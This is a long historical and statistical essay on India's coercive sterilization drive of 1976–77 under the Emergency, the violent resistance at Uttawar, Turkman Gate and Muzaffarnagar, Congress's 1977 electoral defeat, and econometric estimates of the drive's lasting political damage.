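# Political Backlash Against Forced Sterilization and the Lasting Discrediting of Family Planning

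## India's sterilization drive of 1976–77

India's sterilization drive ran from April 1976 to early 1977, while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency. In twelve months doctors performed 8.26 million sterilizations, about three times as many as the year before, and three quarters of the patients were men. Officials had quotas, and many filled them by threatening people with the loss of pay, work, housing or liberty. In March 1977 Gandhi's Congress party lost a national election for the first time, and the new government renounced compulsion in family planning. The drive has a reputation as a policy that defeated its own purpose. Whether it deserves that reputation depends on what it damaged and for how long, and judging this requires first establishing what officials did in 1976, where they did it, and how much force they used.

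### The programme before the Emergency

In 1952 India became the first country with an official programme to slow population growth. Sterilization later became the programme's main method. In a vasectomy, a surgeon cuts the tubes that carry a man's sperm, which takes minutes and needs little aftercare. A tubectomy, which closes a woman's fallopian tubes, is a more serious operation. Both are permanent for practical purposes.

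India's family planning programme began timidly. Oscar Harkavy and Krishna Roy, in a chapter of Robinson and Ross's *The Global Family Planning Revolution* (2007), write that the health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, followed Mahatma Gandhi in opposing artificial contraception. She asked the World Health Organization for help with the rhythm method instead. Its consultant devised a necklace of coloured beads for counting fertile days, but some of the necklaces ended up on the horns of cows. By 1961 India had about 4,000 birth control clinics, but that year's census showed no slowdown in population growth. In 1962 the government set a goal of cutting the annual birth rate from 41 per thousand people to 25 by 1970.

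From then on the programme ran on targets. Officials in Delhi calculated how many people had to accept each method in a year and divided the number among the states. The states divided their shares among districts, the districts among clinics, and the clinics among individual workers. Gulhati (1977), in *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper, argued that these targets had little to do with what villagers wanted. Even years before the Emergency, health workers who missed them could lose their salaries or jobs. The results were predictably poor. In seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62 per cent of the men who had vasectomies had wives aged 38 or more, five or more children, or both, so the operations prevented few births. Sterilization statistics from this period also call for caution, because in another district of the state official records listed 14 per cent of patients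 as over 50, while investigators who checked found 49 per cent.

Governments introduced cash payments along with the targets. Tamil Nadu began paying patients in 1958, and in 1966 the central government set aside a fifth of the family planning budget for patients and the people who recruited them. A vasectomy at first brought 10 to 30 rupees, officially as compensation for lost wages. Mass vasectomy camps later offered more. In 1970 the chief administrator of Ernakulam district in Kerala ran a month-long camp with processions, a raffle, and a package of cash and food worth about a month's income to a typical patient. That camp and a second one the next year performed about 78,000 sterilizations. Gulhati put the payments at 86 and then 114 rupees and thought it unrealistic to call sums that large compensation.

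The sterilization camps peaked in 1972–73. *Achievements of Family Planning Programme*, a yearly series from the statistics ministry (MOSPI), records 3.12 million operations that year, 2.61 million of them vasectomies, and 0.94 million operations the following year. Even before the Emergency, payments, publicity and some official pressure could change the annual total by millions. By March 1976 the couple protection rate, the government's estimate of the share of couples effectively protected from pregnancy by contraception or sterilization, was 19 per cent, with sterilization accounting for 14 of the 19 percentage points.

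Historians tend to stress continuity with earlier policy. *Contraceptive sterilisation*, a history of the operation in Australia, treats the Emergency as the peak of many years of increasingly forceful policy. That seems right about the targets and the payments, but in 1976 more officials had to meet targets, and they had more power over people who refused.

### The Emergency and the April 1976 policy

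On 12 June 1975 a court annulled Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for misuse of government machinery. On 25 June the president, on her advice, declared a state of emergency. The government jailed its opponents, censored the press and suspended civil liberties, and police detained more than 100,000 people over the next 21 months. As a result, a man pressed by officials to have a vasectomy had little hope of help from a judge, a newspaper or an opposition politician.

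Gandhi's twenty-point programme for the Emergency did not mention population, but in February 1976 her younger son Sanjay, who held no government office, put family planning at the top of his own four-point programme. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, which draws on the records of the later official inquiry, describes how senior officials turned his wishes into orders, knowing that he could have them transferred or arrested. In their correspondence they called him "the higher up". His influence was greatest in Delhi and in states where his mother had picked the chief minister: Haryana, Uttar Pradesh, Himachal Pradesh, Rajasthan, Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) argues that he and others focused on family planning because they saw it as a technical fix for poverty.

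In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a National Population Policy. His *Population Policy Statement* aimed to bring the birth rate down from 35 per thousand to 25 by the end of the sixth five-year plan. Singh thought the public was ready for compulsory sterilization but that clinics and administrators in much of the country were not. He therefore ruled out a national law "at least for the time being" and left the states free to pass their own, advising that compulsion begin after three children. States could also reward or penalize their own employees as they saw fit.

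The policy also included milder measures. From 1 May 1976, Singh set the payment for a sterilization at 150 rupees for a person with two children or fewer, 100 with three, and 70 with four or more. These amounts also had to cover drugs and dressings. Every ministry was to promote small families. The government froze each state's seats in parliament on the basis of the 1971 census until 2001, which Singh explained was so that a state would not lose representation by slowing its population growth. It also made 8 per cent of central aid to the states depend on their family planning results.

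In 1976, administrators compelled people to be sterilized by using their ordinary powers over wages, licences, housing and arrest. No compulsory sterilization law came into force. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill in August 1976, but the president of India never assented to it, and Punjab and Haryana held back their own bills to see what would happen.

### How officials produced "cases"

The central government asked the states for about 4.3 million sterilizations in 1976–77, up from about 2.5 million the year before. (The inquiry's figure was 4,255,500. The health minister's answer in the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, recorded in *Targets and achievements in sterilisation operations* (1977), was 4,299,000.) State governments then raised their own targets. Uttar Pradesh went from 400,000 to 1.5 million, Bihar from 300,000 to 600,000 and Andhra Pradesh from 400,000 to 600,000. *Theorizing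 the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* puts the nationwide increase at almost 112 per cent, which implies a combined target of about 9 million. The states fell slightly short of their own targets but performed nearly twice as many sterilizations as the central government had requested.

No state had the medical staff to find that many patients, so chief ministers' offices gave quotas to everyone on the public payroll. The senior official in each state assigned a quota to each district magistrate, who divided it among subordinates. In Andhra Pradesh, each primary health centre had to provide 75 sterilization cases a month. The doctor in charge had a personal quota of 375 in ten months, a nurse-midwife 50, and a schoolteacher 20 in the year. Assam expected about 83 cases a month from staff with no medical role and only 25 from health workers. Bihar's recruiters included teachers,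 village-level workers, supply inspectors and municipal staff.

Clerks had power over villagers that nurses lacked. In an Indian village the state was employer, lender and landlord, and it issued the ration cards and permits. Gulhati noted that even in the earlier programme, revenue officers and the staff who controlled farm credit had been better recruiters than family planning workers because they had more leverage.

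The threat of penalties kept recruiters working. The clearest surviving example is the State of Uttar Pradesh's *The U.P. Government Servants (Special Provisions Relating to Family Planning) Rules, 1976*, which took effect on 2 July. A government employee with three or more children could not be promoted unless he or his wife had been sterilized. After three months he also lost free treatment in government hospitals, subsidized goods, government housing and new cost-of-living payments. If he then had another child, he faced a higher rent and earlier retirement. The exemptions were mainly for older couples and those whose last child was at least ten years old. Rule 11 required every employee to "motivate" other people to be sterilized, and those who failed to do so could lose salary or annual increments.

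Other states put similar pressure on their employees. Bihar stopped paying primary teachers who missed their quotas, Assam ordered the dismissal of underperforming extension educators, and Rajasthan told district officers that family planning results would go into the confidential reports that decided their promotions. Haryana ordered all its eligible employees to be sterilized by the end of 1976.

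Officials under that kind of pressure could pass it down. Teachers threatened pupils with lower marks if their parents did not have the operation. Ticket inspectors offered passengers without tickets a vasectomy in place of a fine or jail, and contractors told day labourers to have one or lose their wages. Some of this reached parliament while it was happening. The Lok Sabha's *Supplementary Demands for Grants (General), 1976-77* (1976) records a debate on 3 November 1976 over the government's request for another 480 million rupees for family planning. Dinen Bhattacharyya, a member from West Bengal, complained that teachers had to bring in two or three sterilization cases or go without salary. He added that Delhi's administration demanded a sterilization certificate even for temporary work, and that one of its hospitals turned away accident victims who had none. These were a politician's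 allegations. The one about the hospital is hard to check, but the one about teachers matches orders that the inquiry later collected.

The most extreme coercion came from the police. Senior officers in Haryana, meeting in October 1976, agreed that the arrival of police in large numbers was often enough to break resistance. That month a senior officer in Karnataka instructed his men to send arrested beggars to hospital for sterilization. On 6 November police surrounded the Haryana village of Uttawar, arrested the men and took them to a clinic for vasectomies, although doctors objected that some were not eligible.

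The quotas also help explain why most of the patients were men. A vasectomy was quicker than sterilizing a woman, and recruiters could find men at stations, in markets and in offices without going into anyone's home.

### How much of it was coercion?

Recruiters had four ways of getting patients, which discussions of the drive often fail to distinguish. They could persuade people by explaining the operation and accepting a refusal. They could pay them. They could penalize them by withholding something they already had or would normally get, such as wages, a licence, a ration card or a hospital bed. Economists and administrators call this a disincentive. Or they could use physical force, which includes arrest and the threat of arrest.

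Coercion here means penalties and physical force, whether officials used them or only threatened to. The usual medical standard is stricter. *Down But Not Out*, a review of vasectomy programmes, puts it as "free, informed, and voluntary choice", and paying a hungry labourer a month's income might well fail it. Payment still differs from coercion as defined here because a man who turns down money is no worse off than before the offer, unlike a man who loses his job for refusing an operation. Gulhati doubted that "civilized pressure" could be distinguished from coercion at all in 1976, when citizens had so little recourse to the courts. Local officials could apply a disincentive that looked moderate on paper however they chose.

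Coercion of a recruiter also does not prove that the patient was coerced. A teacher who feared for her salary was under coercion herself, but she might still have found a man who wanted a vasectomy and was glad of the money.

Nobody knows what share of the sterilizations was forced. In 2025 a member of parliament asked the government whether its records separated forced from voluntary sterilizations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' reply, *Data on Sterilization* (2025), gives targets and totals by state but does not separate the two. *Sterilization regret in India* asserts that most of the roughly 8 million operations were forced, but gives no count of its own.

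The best argument that coercion was widespread is indirect. By official figures, doctors sterilized nearly 5 million people between April and October 1976, against fewer than 1 million in the same months of 1975. Gulhati reasoned that publicity and new payments could not have worked so fast and that no compulsory law was in force, so the increase must have come from administrative pressure or coercion. The payment schedule supports this reasoning, because Tamil Nadu and Maharashtra had already been paying around 100 rupees. The new rates were little improvement there, and for a man with four children they may have been a cut. But the argument cannot distinguish threats, such as the loss of a ration card, from physical force, such as being taken away in a police van. Gulhati also left open whether the increase "really took place", since officials whose pay depended on the numbers had a strong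 incentive to report sterilizations that never happened.

Harkavy and Roy, citing earlier work, report that states implemented few of the harsh measures they announced. This fits poorly with the stopped salaries in Bihar. The limited implementation may also matter less than it seems to, because threats alone can fill a quota.

Researchers lack a count of coerced sterilizations, so they use excess sterilization, meaning the operations in 1976–77 beyond what earlier years would predict. The excess depends on which years are used for comparison. By MOSPI's totals, it is about 5.6 million over the year before, 5.1 million over the camp peak of 1972–73, and 6.2 million over the average of the previous five years. Vasectomies made up about 85 per cent of the increase over the year before. Excess sterilization is a rough proxy for coercion because it includes willing patients attracted by the payments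 and patients who existed only on paper, and omits anyone whom officials coerced in an ordinary year.

### The Shah Commission

The new government appointed the Shah Commission on 28 May 1977 to investigate abuses during the Emergency. J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice of India, led it. Its final report went before parliament on 31 August 1978. Most of what is known about the quotas and orders of 1976 comes from the documents the commission gathered.

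According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilized. The deaths come to about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years 1975–77. Some of these deaths may have had other causes, but others may have gone unreported because local officials had little reason to report a death in their own camp. Even the drive's defenders could not call an unmarried person without children a proper candidate, so each well-founded complaint suggests that a recruiter had stopped caring whom he brought in.

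Complaints are a poor measure of scale, though. Only about 600 of the 48,500 that the commission received concerned family planning, according to *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, compared with 8 million operations. Most of the men affected were poor, and many could not read. The inquiry was also partly political, since the people who set it up had just defeated Gandhi and some had been her prisoners. After she returned to office in 1980, her government withdrew the report from circulation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt*. The special courts that parliament had created for Emergency cases never held a trial.

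### An uneven drive, and how researchers use it

The commission's state-by-state figures, which the ministry reprinted in 2025, vary enormously.

| State or territory | Operations 1975–76 | Central target 1976–77 | Operations 1976–77 | Multiple of the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 8.9 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 6.5 |
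| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 6.2 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 741,713 | 4.5 |
| West Bengal | 206,421 | 392,500 | 880,000 | 4.3 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 3.8 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 2.1 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 1.4 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 1.3 |

Sanjay Gandhi's influence, which extended to Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh and Delhi but not to Kerala, explains part of the pattern. But sterilizations more than quadrupled in West Bengal and Andhra Pradesh, which were not among the places he dominated.

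The table also shows why researchers prefer excess to raw totals. Kerala, with about 3 million couples of reproductive age by Gulhati's figures, had roughly 69 operations per thousand couples in 1976–77. Uttar Pradesh, with 17 million, had about 49. Uttar Pradesh was notorious for force, yet its rate was lower than that of Kerala, where the pace of sterilization barely changed. Excess can also mislead. Maharashtra's total was already high in 1975–76, when the Emergency had begun, so the baseline hides any pressure its officials applied early.

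State totals hide differences between districts, because the quotas passed through district magistrates. Andhra Pradesh split its target among 22 districts, and a zealous magistrate could run a very different campaign from an easygoing one under the same chief minister. Later studies use this local variation in difference-in-differences analyses, which compare the change over time in heavily affected places with the change in lightly affected ones.

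Suppose, for example, that the drive was intense in district A and barely reached district B, and that researchers know what share of families in each used the government clinic before and after the drive.

| | 1971 | 1981 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| District A (heavily affected) | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| District B (lightly affected) | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

Clinic use rose by 5 points in district A and 15 points in district B, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the drive lowered clinic use in A by 10 points compared with what it would otherwise have been. A's increase alone would suggest that the drive did no harm. The 20-point gap between the districts in 1981 would overstate the harm, because A was already 10 points behind B before the drive.

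The method assumes that without the drive, district A would have followed the same path as district B, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can make it more believable by showing that the two districts moved together in earlier years, but they cannot prove it. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* describes the Emergency as a "quasi-experimental setup" rather than a true experiment, since nobody assigned quotas at random. A magistrate who was ruthless about vasectomies may also have been ruthless about arrests or slum clearance, and the method would attribute the resentment from all of these to sterilization.

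If news of the drive also frightened people in district B, part of the damage appears in both rows of the table and the subtraction removes it. A study of this kind can therefore show that the worst-hit places suffered more than others, but it cannot detect a loss of trust shared by the whole country. Such a loss could have occurred even if the result is zero.

### Five things that coercion might discredit

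Discrediting means a loss of votes, funds, users or trust that something suffers because people associate it with coercion. In India in 1977 there were at least five candidates, and each would leave a different trace:

- The party that ordered the drive could lose votes.
- The method, vasectomy, could lose patients, even among couples who went on using other kinds of birth control.
- The programme, meaning the government's family planning staff, budgets and targets, could lose money and political backing.
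- The health service could lose the people it treated, if families began to avoid vaccinators and clinics that had nothing to do with sterilization.
- The cause, the belief that smaller families and slower population growth are worth having, could lose supporters.

People's votes, their trust in health services and the number of children they want need not change together. A man who had a vasectomy under threat might vote against Congress and keep his children away from the clinic, yet still want no more children. His neighbour might forgive the party but refuse ever to have surgery.

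People at the time disagreed about how far the damage went. Gulhati, writing within months of the election, thought the backlash had discredited family planning and soured relations between government and people generally, and predicted that other social policies would suffer as well. Bhattacharyya, who called forcible sterilization a criminal offence, objected mainly to the method of enforcement, saying in the same speech: "Nobody is against family planning or that there should be small families."

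## Resistance to the drive and the Congress defeat of 1977

Open refusal was dangerous in 1976, so many people resisted the drive by trying to avoid it. A local editor told The Hindu on the fortieth anniversary of the Emergency that people in Muzaffarnagar, a town in Uttar Pradesh, had bribed officials to leave them alone. In Haryana, men from the village of Uttawar hid in the Aravalli hills. Resistance turned violent in a few places where whole communities refused together.

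The police raid on Uttawar that November followed weeks of argument. Most of the villagers were Meo Muslims, who opposed the programme, and officials feared that neighbouring villages would copy them. In October the authorities cut the village's electricity twice and opened firearms cases against residents. The elders offered to send men for vasectomies after the planting season, but officials would not wait. The police came at about three in the morning, ordered the men out by loudspeaker and broke into houses to find the rest. Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* describes how police pushed one villager, Deenu, into a vehicle with 14 friends. Later accounts usually say that about 800 men were sterilized. That is also the usual figure for all the eligible men in the village, so the true number was lower if any of those who hid escaped.

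### Turkman Gate and Muzaffarnagar

The best-known clash took place on 19 April 1976, in the drive's first weeks, at Turkman Gate in Old Delhi. It was only partly about sterilization. The city's development authority had been demolishing houses there since 13 April, and Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* reports that officials had also set up sterilization camps in the area. The government's account, given by a deputy minister in the Lok Sabha's *Statement re. Incidents in Turkman Gate Area of Delhi on 19-4-1976* (1976), does not mention the camps. It describes a protest against demolition that grew from 500 people to about 3,000 after midday prayers. The deputy minister said that the crowd threw bricks, bottles and bulbs of acid, injuring 34 officials, and that the police fired only after canes and tear gas had failed. He gave the number of dead as six.

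Nobody has settled the death toll. *Turkman gate demolition and rioting* lists three figures: a police officer admitted to the Shah Commission that eight people had died, the researchers John Dayal and Ajoy Bose counted 12, and the officer who gave the order to fire said at least 20. In July 1977 the new government, answering a question in the Lok Sabha (1977), still left the number to the inquiry. The official figure of six is best treated as a minimum, because the government that announced it controlled the press and its own officers later gave higher figures.

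At Muzaffarnagar the dispute was plainly about sterilization. On 18 October 1976 armed police surrounded the Khalapar neighbourhood and called on people to come out for the operation, while announcers at the local mosque urged Muslims not to give in. According to the editor who spoke to The Hindu, who was an eyewitness, someone threw an object from a roof at the district magistrate, who took it for a bomb and ordered the police to fire on an unarmed crowd. Families say that 25 people died, 23 Muslims and two Hindu passers-by, and that police killed four more at nearby Kairana. According to a complaint to India's minorities commission, reported by Business Standard, six of the 25 were boys. Live History India puts the toll above 50, but the figure of 25 has better support because the victims' names are painted on the walls where they died. The Janata government, which replaced Gandhi's in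 1977, set up an inquiry under a retired judge, but the state assembly never received the report. Officials told The Hindu that it was in a cupboard and the key had been lost.

Muslims were prominent in all three confrontations. Residents thought officials were singling them out, and they may have been right. But a mosque also makes collective resistance easier by providing a meeting place and a loudspeaker, so the pattern does not prove that Muslims suffered more coercion than others.

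Censorship kept these events out of Indian newspapers, but many Indians learned of the Turkman Gate killings from foreign broadcasters such as the BBC. Blair (1980), in *Mrs Gandhi's Emergency, The Indian Elections of 1977, Pluralism and Marxism*, noted that people within India also seem to have known widely about Muzaffarnagar at the time. Stories about the drive even reached districts where officials had sterilized hardly anyone. A villager who heard that police were dragging men to camps had no trustworthy newspaper in which to check whether this was true or whether his own village was next.

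### The campaign of January to March 1977

On 18 January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March, which she seems to have expected to win. In *The 1977 Parliamentary Elections in India* (1977), Myron Weiner, an American political scientist who was in India for the vote, attributes this expectation to a fairly good harvest, slower inflation than before the Emergency, and the large crowds that came to hear her son Sanjay. Weiner thought that her government had lost touch with public opinion, as authoritarian governments often do. Unusually for such a government, it then held an honest election.

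Two days later four opposition parties announced that they would contest the election together as the Janata ("People's") Party. They were the Socialists, the Hindu nationalist Jana Sangh, a faction that had left Congress in 1969, and the Bharatiya Lok Dal, which was strong among northern farmers. Earlier attempts to unite had failed, but now the parties had only weeks to prepare and feared that defeat would make the Emergency's restrictions permanent. Jayaprakash Narayan, the elderly socialist whose protests had preceded the Emergency, also refused to campaign for a divided opposition. Most of the party's candidates had spent much of the previous 18 months in jail.

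In early February Jagjivan Ram, a senior minister and the best-known leader of India's Harijans (the castes then also called untouchable), resigned and formed his own party, which allied with Janata. Gandhi feared that more of her members of parliament would follow him, so she let most of them stand again. That left little room for Sanjay's followers in the Youth Congress, who had expected 150 to 200 of the party's 542 candidacies and got about 20.

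Janata asked voters to choose "democracy or dictatorship". In the north, sterilization was one of its main examples of dictatorship. Speakers described villagers who could not get a loan or licence without the operation, officials who dragged men to camps to fill a quota, and patients who died of infections. They also repeated slum dwellers' accounts of officials who offered to stop demolitions in return for vasectomies. The imam of Delhi's largest mosque campaigned against the government before large Muslim audiences.

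Weiner describes Congress leaders as alternately denying the reports, conceding a few "excesses" and blaming overzealous local officials. Blaming officials did further damage. The president of a federation of government employees publicly rejected the charge, and many local officials were bitter about it. The party was now blaming teachers and clerks for filling quotas that it had imposed and that they had met under threat of losing their pay. A year later Gandhi, quoted by Blair, attributed the excesses to "infiltrators from outside who wanted to discredit the Emergency".

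### The result

Congress fell from 352 seats to 154, and from 43.7 per cent of the vote to 34.5. Janata won 298 seats and 43 per cent, and its leader, Morarji Desai, became prime minister. Gandhi lost her constituency by about 50,000 votes, and Sanjay lost his. Turnout rose from 55 to 60 per cent.

Congress's loss of seats in 1977 exaggerates its loss of support. In Indian elections the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, even without a majority. In 1971 Congress won about two thirds of the seats with 44 per cent of the vote, because its opponents split the rest. In 1977 they mostly stood together, and Congress won 28 per cent of the seats with 35 per cent of the vote. The loss of seats therefore reflects the merger of the opposition as well as the damage the Emergency did to Congress's reputation. But the merger cannot explain the whole defeat. Weiner pointed out that in many constituencies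 of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, Congress candidates who had won at least 40 per cent of the vote in 1971 fell to 20 or even 15 per cent.

The vote split between north and south. Congress won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, none of the 54 in Bihar, and none in Haryana, Himachal Pradesh or Delhi. It kept one seat each in Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan. In the south it won 41 of 42 seats in Andhra Pradesh and 26 of 28 in Karnataka, and with its allies it dominated Kerala and Tamil Nadu. IndiaSpend's *90% of Hindi Voters Sealed Indira Gandhi's Fate* calculates that, compared with 1971, Congress lost 168 seats in six states it classes as Hindi-speaking and gained one seat across six other states.

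Votes also shifted in the south. In Karnataka the Congress share fell 14 points, from 71 to 57 per cent, a larger drop than the national one. The party had started so far ahead that this did it very little harm. In Andhra Pradesh Janata won 32 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for its component parties in 1971.

### How much did sterilization matter?

Two weeks after the vote, TIME magazine published Malkin's *The Issue that Inflamed India* with an introduction that ranked sterilization above every other cause of Gandhi's defeat. Weiner was more guarded. He wrote that Janata really had a single issue, the restoration of democracy, and that its speakers discussed political arrests about as often as sterilization. They could also appeal to the specific grievances of nearly every audience. Industrial workers had lost their annual bonuses and the right to strike, and salaried employees had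 to put part of their pay rises into government bonds.

The north–south split helps separate the causes. Censorship and political arrests affected the whole country, so they alone cannot easily explain why Congress lost every seat in Bihar and almost none in Andhra Pradesh. Slum clearance was more local. Homegrown's *The Untold Story Of 'The Turkman Gate Massacre' During India's Emergency* puts the number of people displaced during the Emergency at about 700,000. They were angry, and Janata won by one of its largest margins in the Delhi constituency where many of them had been resettled. But Weiner found that villages and cities in the same region swung similarly, and most of the villages had seen no slum clearance.

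The opposition's strength is harder to rule out as an explanation for Congress's losses, because it varied by region in much the same way as the drive. The Bharatiya Lok Dal was a northern party. Blair saw signs that Janata's rural support in the north came from middling farmers, whose interests differed from those of the larger landowners who had backed Gandhi. Some of these farmers might have left Congress even without the sterilization drive. In the south, Ali pointed out in *The Fall of Congress in India*, Congress was not the traditional ruling party in Kerala or Tamil Nadu. Voters there who wanted to punish the established party had less reason to choose Janata.

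The number of people sterilized is also too small to explain the swing on its own. In Uttar Pradesh, doctors performed about 959,000 operations between July 1975 and March 1977, in a state with 52 million registered voters. Even if every patient and a spouse had abandoned Congress, they would have made up less than 4 per cent of the electorate. To have lowered the party's vote by 20 points or more, sterilization must have turned people against Congress who never had the operation. That is quite possible, because one order could threaten a whole village, and every teacher with a quota had a grievance whether or not she filled it.

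Many of the patients had reason to resent the drive. *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* (Sur, 2022) cites a 1978 survey of people sterilized during it, in which about 72 per cent said that government officials had influenced them to have the operation. Only 19 per cent had decided on their own, and friends or relatives had persuaded the rest. Influence can be milder than force, but nobody in the survey gave the money as their reason.

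Weiner concluded more broadly that the most important source of discontent was the arbitrary power of officials and well-connected local bullies, which lay behind sterilization and most of the other complaints. Villages and neighbourhoods had their own "little Sanjays". This seems more convincing to me than TIME's version because it explains how a drive that operated on so few voters could anger so many. It also means there may be no separate "sterilization effect" to find, since much of rural north India experienced the Emergency as a recruiter demanding a vasectomy.

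### A test with state figures

If sterilization caused the defeat, Congress should have done worst where the drive was heaviest. On 28 July 1977 the new health minister gave parliament the number of operations in each state from July 1975 to March 1977, recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Tubectomy and Vasectomy operations during 26th June, 1975—20th March, 1977* (1977). Dividing each state's total by its number of registered voters, taken from the Election Commission of India's *Statistical Report on General Elections, 1977 to the Sixth Lok Sabha* (1978), gives a rough measure of the programme's reach.

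The next-to-last column of the table below shows how abruptly the programme grew in each state. It is the increase in operations from the state's 1975–76 total, divided by that total, so a value of 1 means that operations doubled. The figures are those the Ministry of Home Affairs reprinted.

| State or territory | Operations per 1,000 voters | Excess ratio, 1976–77 | Congress seats, 1977 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
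| Madhya Pradesh | 48 | 7.9 | 1 of 40 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 18 | 5.5 | 0 of 85 |
| Delhi | 62 | 5.2 | 0 of 7 |
| Himachal Pradesh | 60 | 5.0 | 0 of 4 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 32 | 3.5 | 41 of 42 |
| West Bengal | 43 | 3.3 | 3 of 42 |
| Rajasthan | 29 | 3.2 | 1 of 25 |
| Bihar | 21 | 3.1 | 0 of 54 |
| Karnataka | 32 | 3.1 | 26 of 28 |
| Haryana | 48 | 2.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Punjab | 23 | 1.6 | 0 of 13 |
| Orissa | 35 | 1.6 | 4 of 21 |
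| Tamil Nadu | 30 | 1.1 | 14 of 39 |
| Gujarat | 32 | 1.1 | 10 of 26 |
| Assam | 50 | 0.5 | 10 of 14 |
| Maharashtra | 50 | 0.4 | 20 of 48 |
| Kerala | 31 | 0.3 | 11 of 20 |

The number of sterilizations per voter in a state was almost unrelated to the share of seats Congress won there, with a correlation of about −0.1. Uttar Pradesh and Bihar had the two lowest sterilization rates in the table, and Congress lost every seat in both. Assam had one of the highest rates, and Congress won 10 of its 14 seats.

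The excess ratio correlates more strongly, at about −0.4. In the four places where the programme grew most abruptly, Congress won one of 136 seats. This fits the idea that voters reacted more to sudden pressure than to sterilization itself, because Kerala and Maharashtra had been performing many operations for years. But with only 17 states, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

Several states break the pattern. Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka had about the same excess ratios as Bihar and Haryana but the opposite election result. Weiner argued that the south stayed loyal to Congress because the excesses had not reached it, but in Andhra Pradesh, at least, the excess ratio and the health workers' quotas suggest otherwise. Officials in the south may have used less force to fill their quotas, which these totals do not measure. Or southern voters may have suffered similar pressure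 but had no strong local opposition to vote for.

The effect of sterilization on the vote is harder to isolate in Punjab and West Bengal. Congress won no seats in Punjab, where the programme had grown only moderately, but it faced the Akali Dal, a well-organized regional party allied with Janata. In West Bengal the drive was heavy and Congress lost badly, but the Communists and their allies won more seats than Janata did. Voters there also had reason to resent Congress for the state government's violence against Communists.

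### Sur's study of elections from 1962 to 2019

The economist Pramod Kumar Sur made the most thorough attempt to measure the drive's electoral damage to Congress. He used data on about 89,500 candidacies, from every Lok Sabha election between 1962 and 2019, to examine whether the Emergency had hurt Congress candidates and for how long.

Sur first used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Congress candidates' results after 1976 with the change for other candidates. By this estimate, the Emergency reduced Congress's vote share in later elections by about 4.4 percentage points and its candidates' chance of winning by about 28 points. The comparison is questionable, as he acknowledged, because Congress had governed India since independence, and a dominant party may decline for many reasons that do not affect a minor party or an independent.

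He therefore added a third comparison, between states, which makes the method a triple difference. Suppose Congress's average vote falls by 2 points more than its rivals' vote in a lightly affected state, and by 8 points more in a heavily affected one. The triple-difference estimate is the difference between the two, 6 points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that weakened Congress equally across the country, such as national scandals or weariness with the party.

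Sur's measure of exposure is the excess ratio in the table above, calculated from the health ministry's yearbooks. One unit is an increase equal to a state's entire 1975–76 total. In his main estimate, each unit reduced Congress's vote share by an average of 0.87 points across all elections from 1977 to 2019, with a standard error of 0.31. At the average exposure of 3.38 units, that is a loss of about 3 points. Congress's chance of winning fell by 3.5 points per unit, or about 12 points at average exposure. The results were similar when he counted only vasectomies.

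These averages hide large swings between elections. Sur also estimated a separate effect for each general election, relative to 1971.

| Election | Vote share, points per unit | Standard error | Chance of winning, points per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | −0.3 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 1967 | +0.2 | 0.4 | +3.9 |
| 1977 | −2.1 | 0.4 | −7.1 |
| 1980 | −0.8 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 1984 | +1.0 | 0.4 | +2.6 |
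| 1989 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −4.1 |
| 1991 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| 1996 | −1.6 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 1998 | −1.3 | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| 1999 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| 2004 | −1.7 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| 2009 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2014 | 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2019 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −3.0 |

The 1977 result is the largest. It implies that, at average exposure, the drive reduced Congress's vote by about 7 points relative to other candidates. But the estimate also includes anything else that hurt Congress more in high-excess states than elsewhere, above all a united opposition with its base in the north. It therefore does not show that sterilization caused three quarters of the 9.2-point fall in the party's national vote.

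The standard errors are also a problem, because Sur clustered them by constituency even though the excess ratio has a single value for each state. All 85 constituencies in Uttar Pradesh share the same exposure, so they amount to one piece of evidence about how a state with a ratio of 5.5 voted, but his method treats them as largely independent. If some other event turned the whole of Uttar Pradesh against Congress, the calculation would make the result look far more certain than it is. India has only about thirty states and territories, and a few large ones supply most of the candidates. Clustering by state would probably produce larger errors, and some of the weaker results might no longer be statistically significant.

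The comparison before the Emergency is reassuring for vote share, since the 1962 and 1967 estimates are close to zero, but less so for the chance of winning. In 1967, Congress candidates in the states that later had high excess ratios did significantly better, relative to 1971, than the method assumes, so their advantage was already shrinking before Sanjay Gandhi's programme began.

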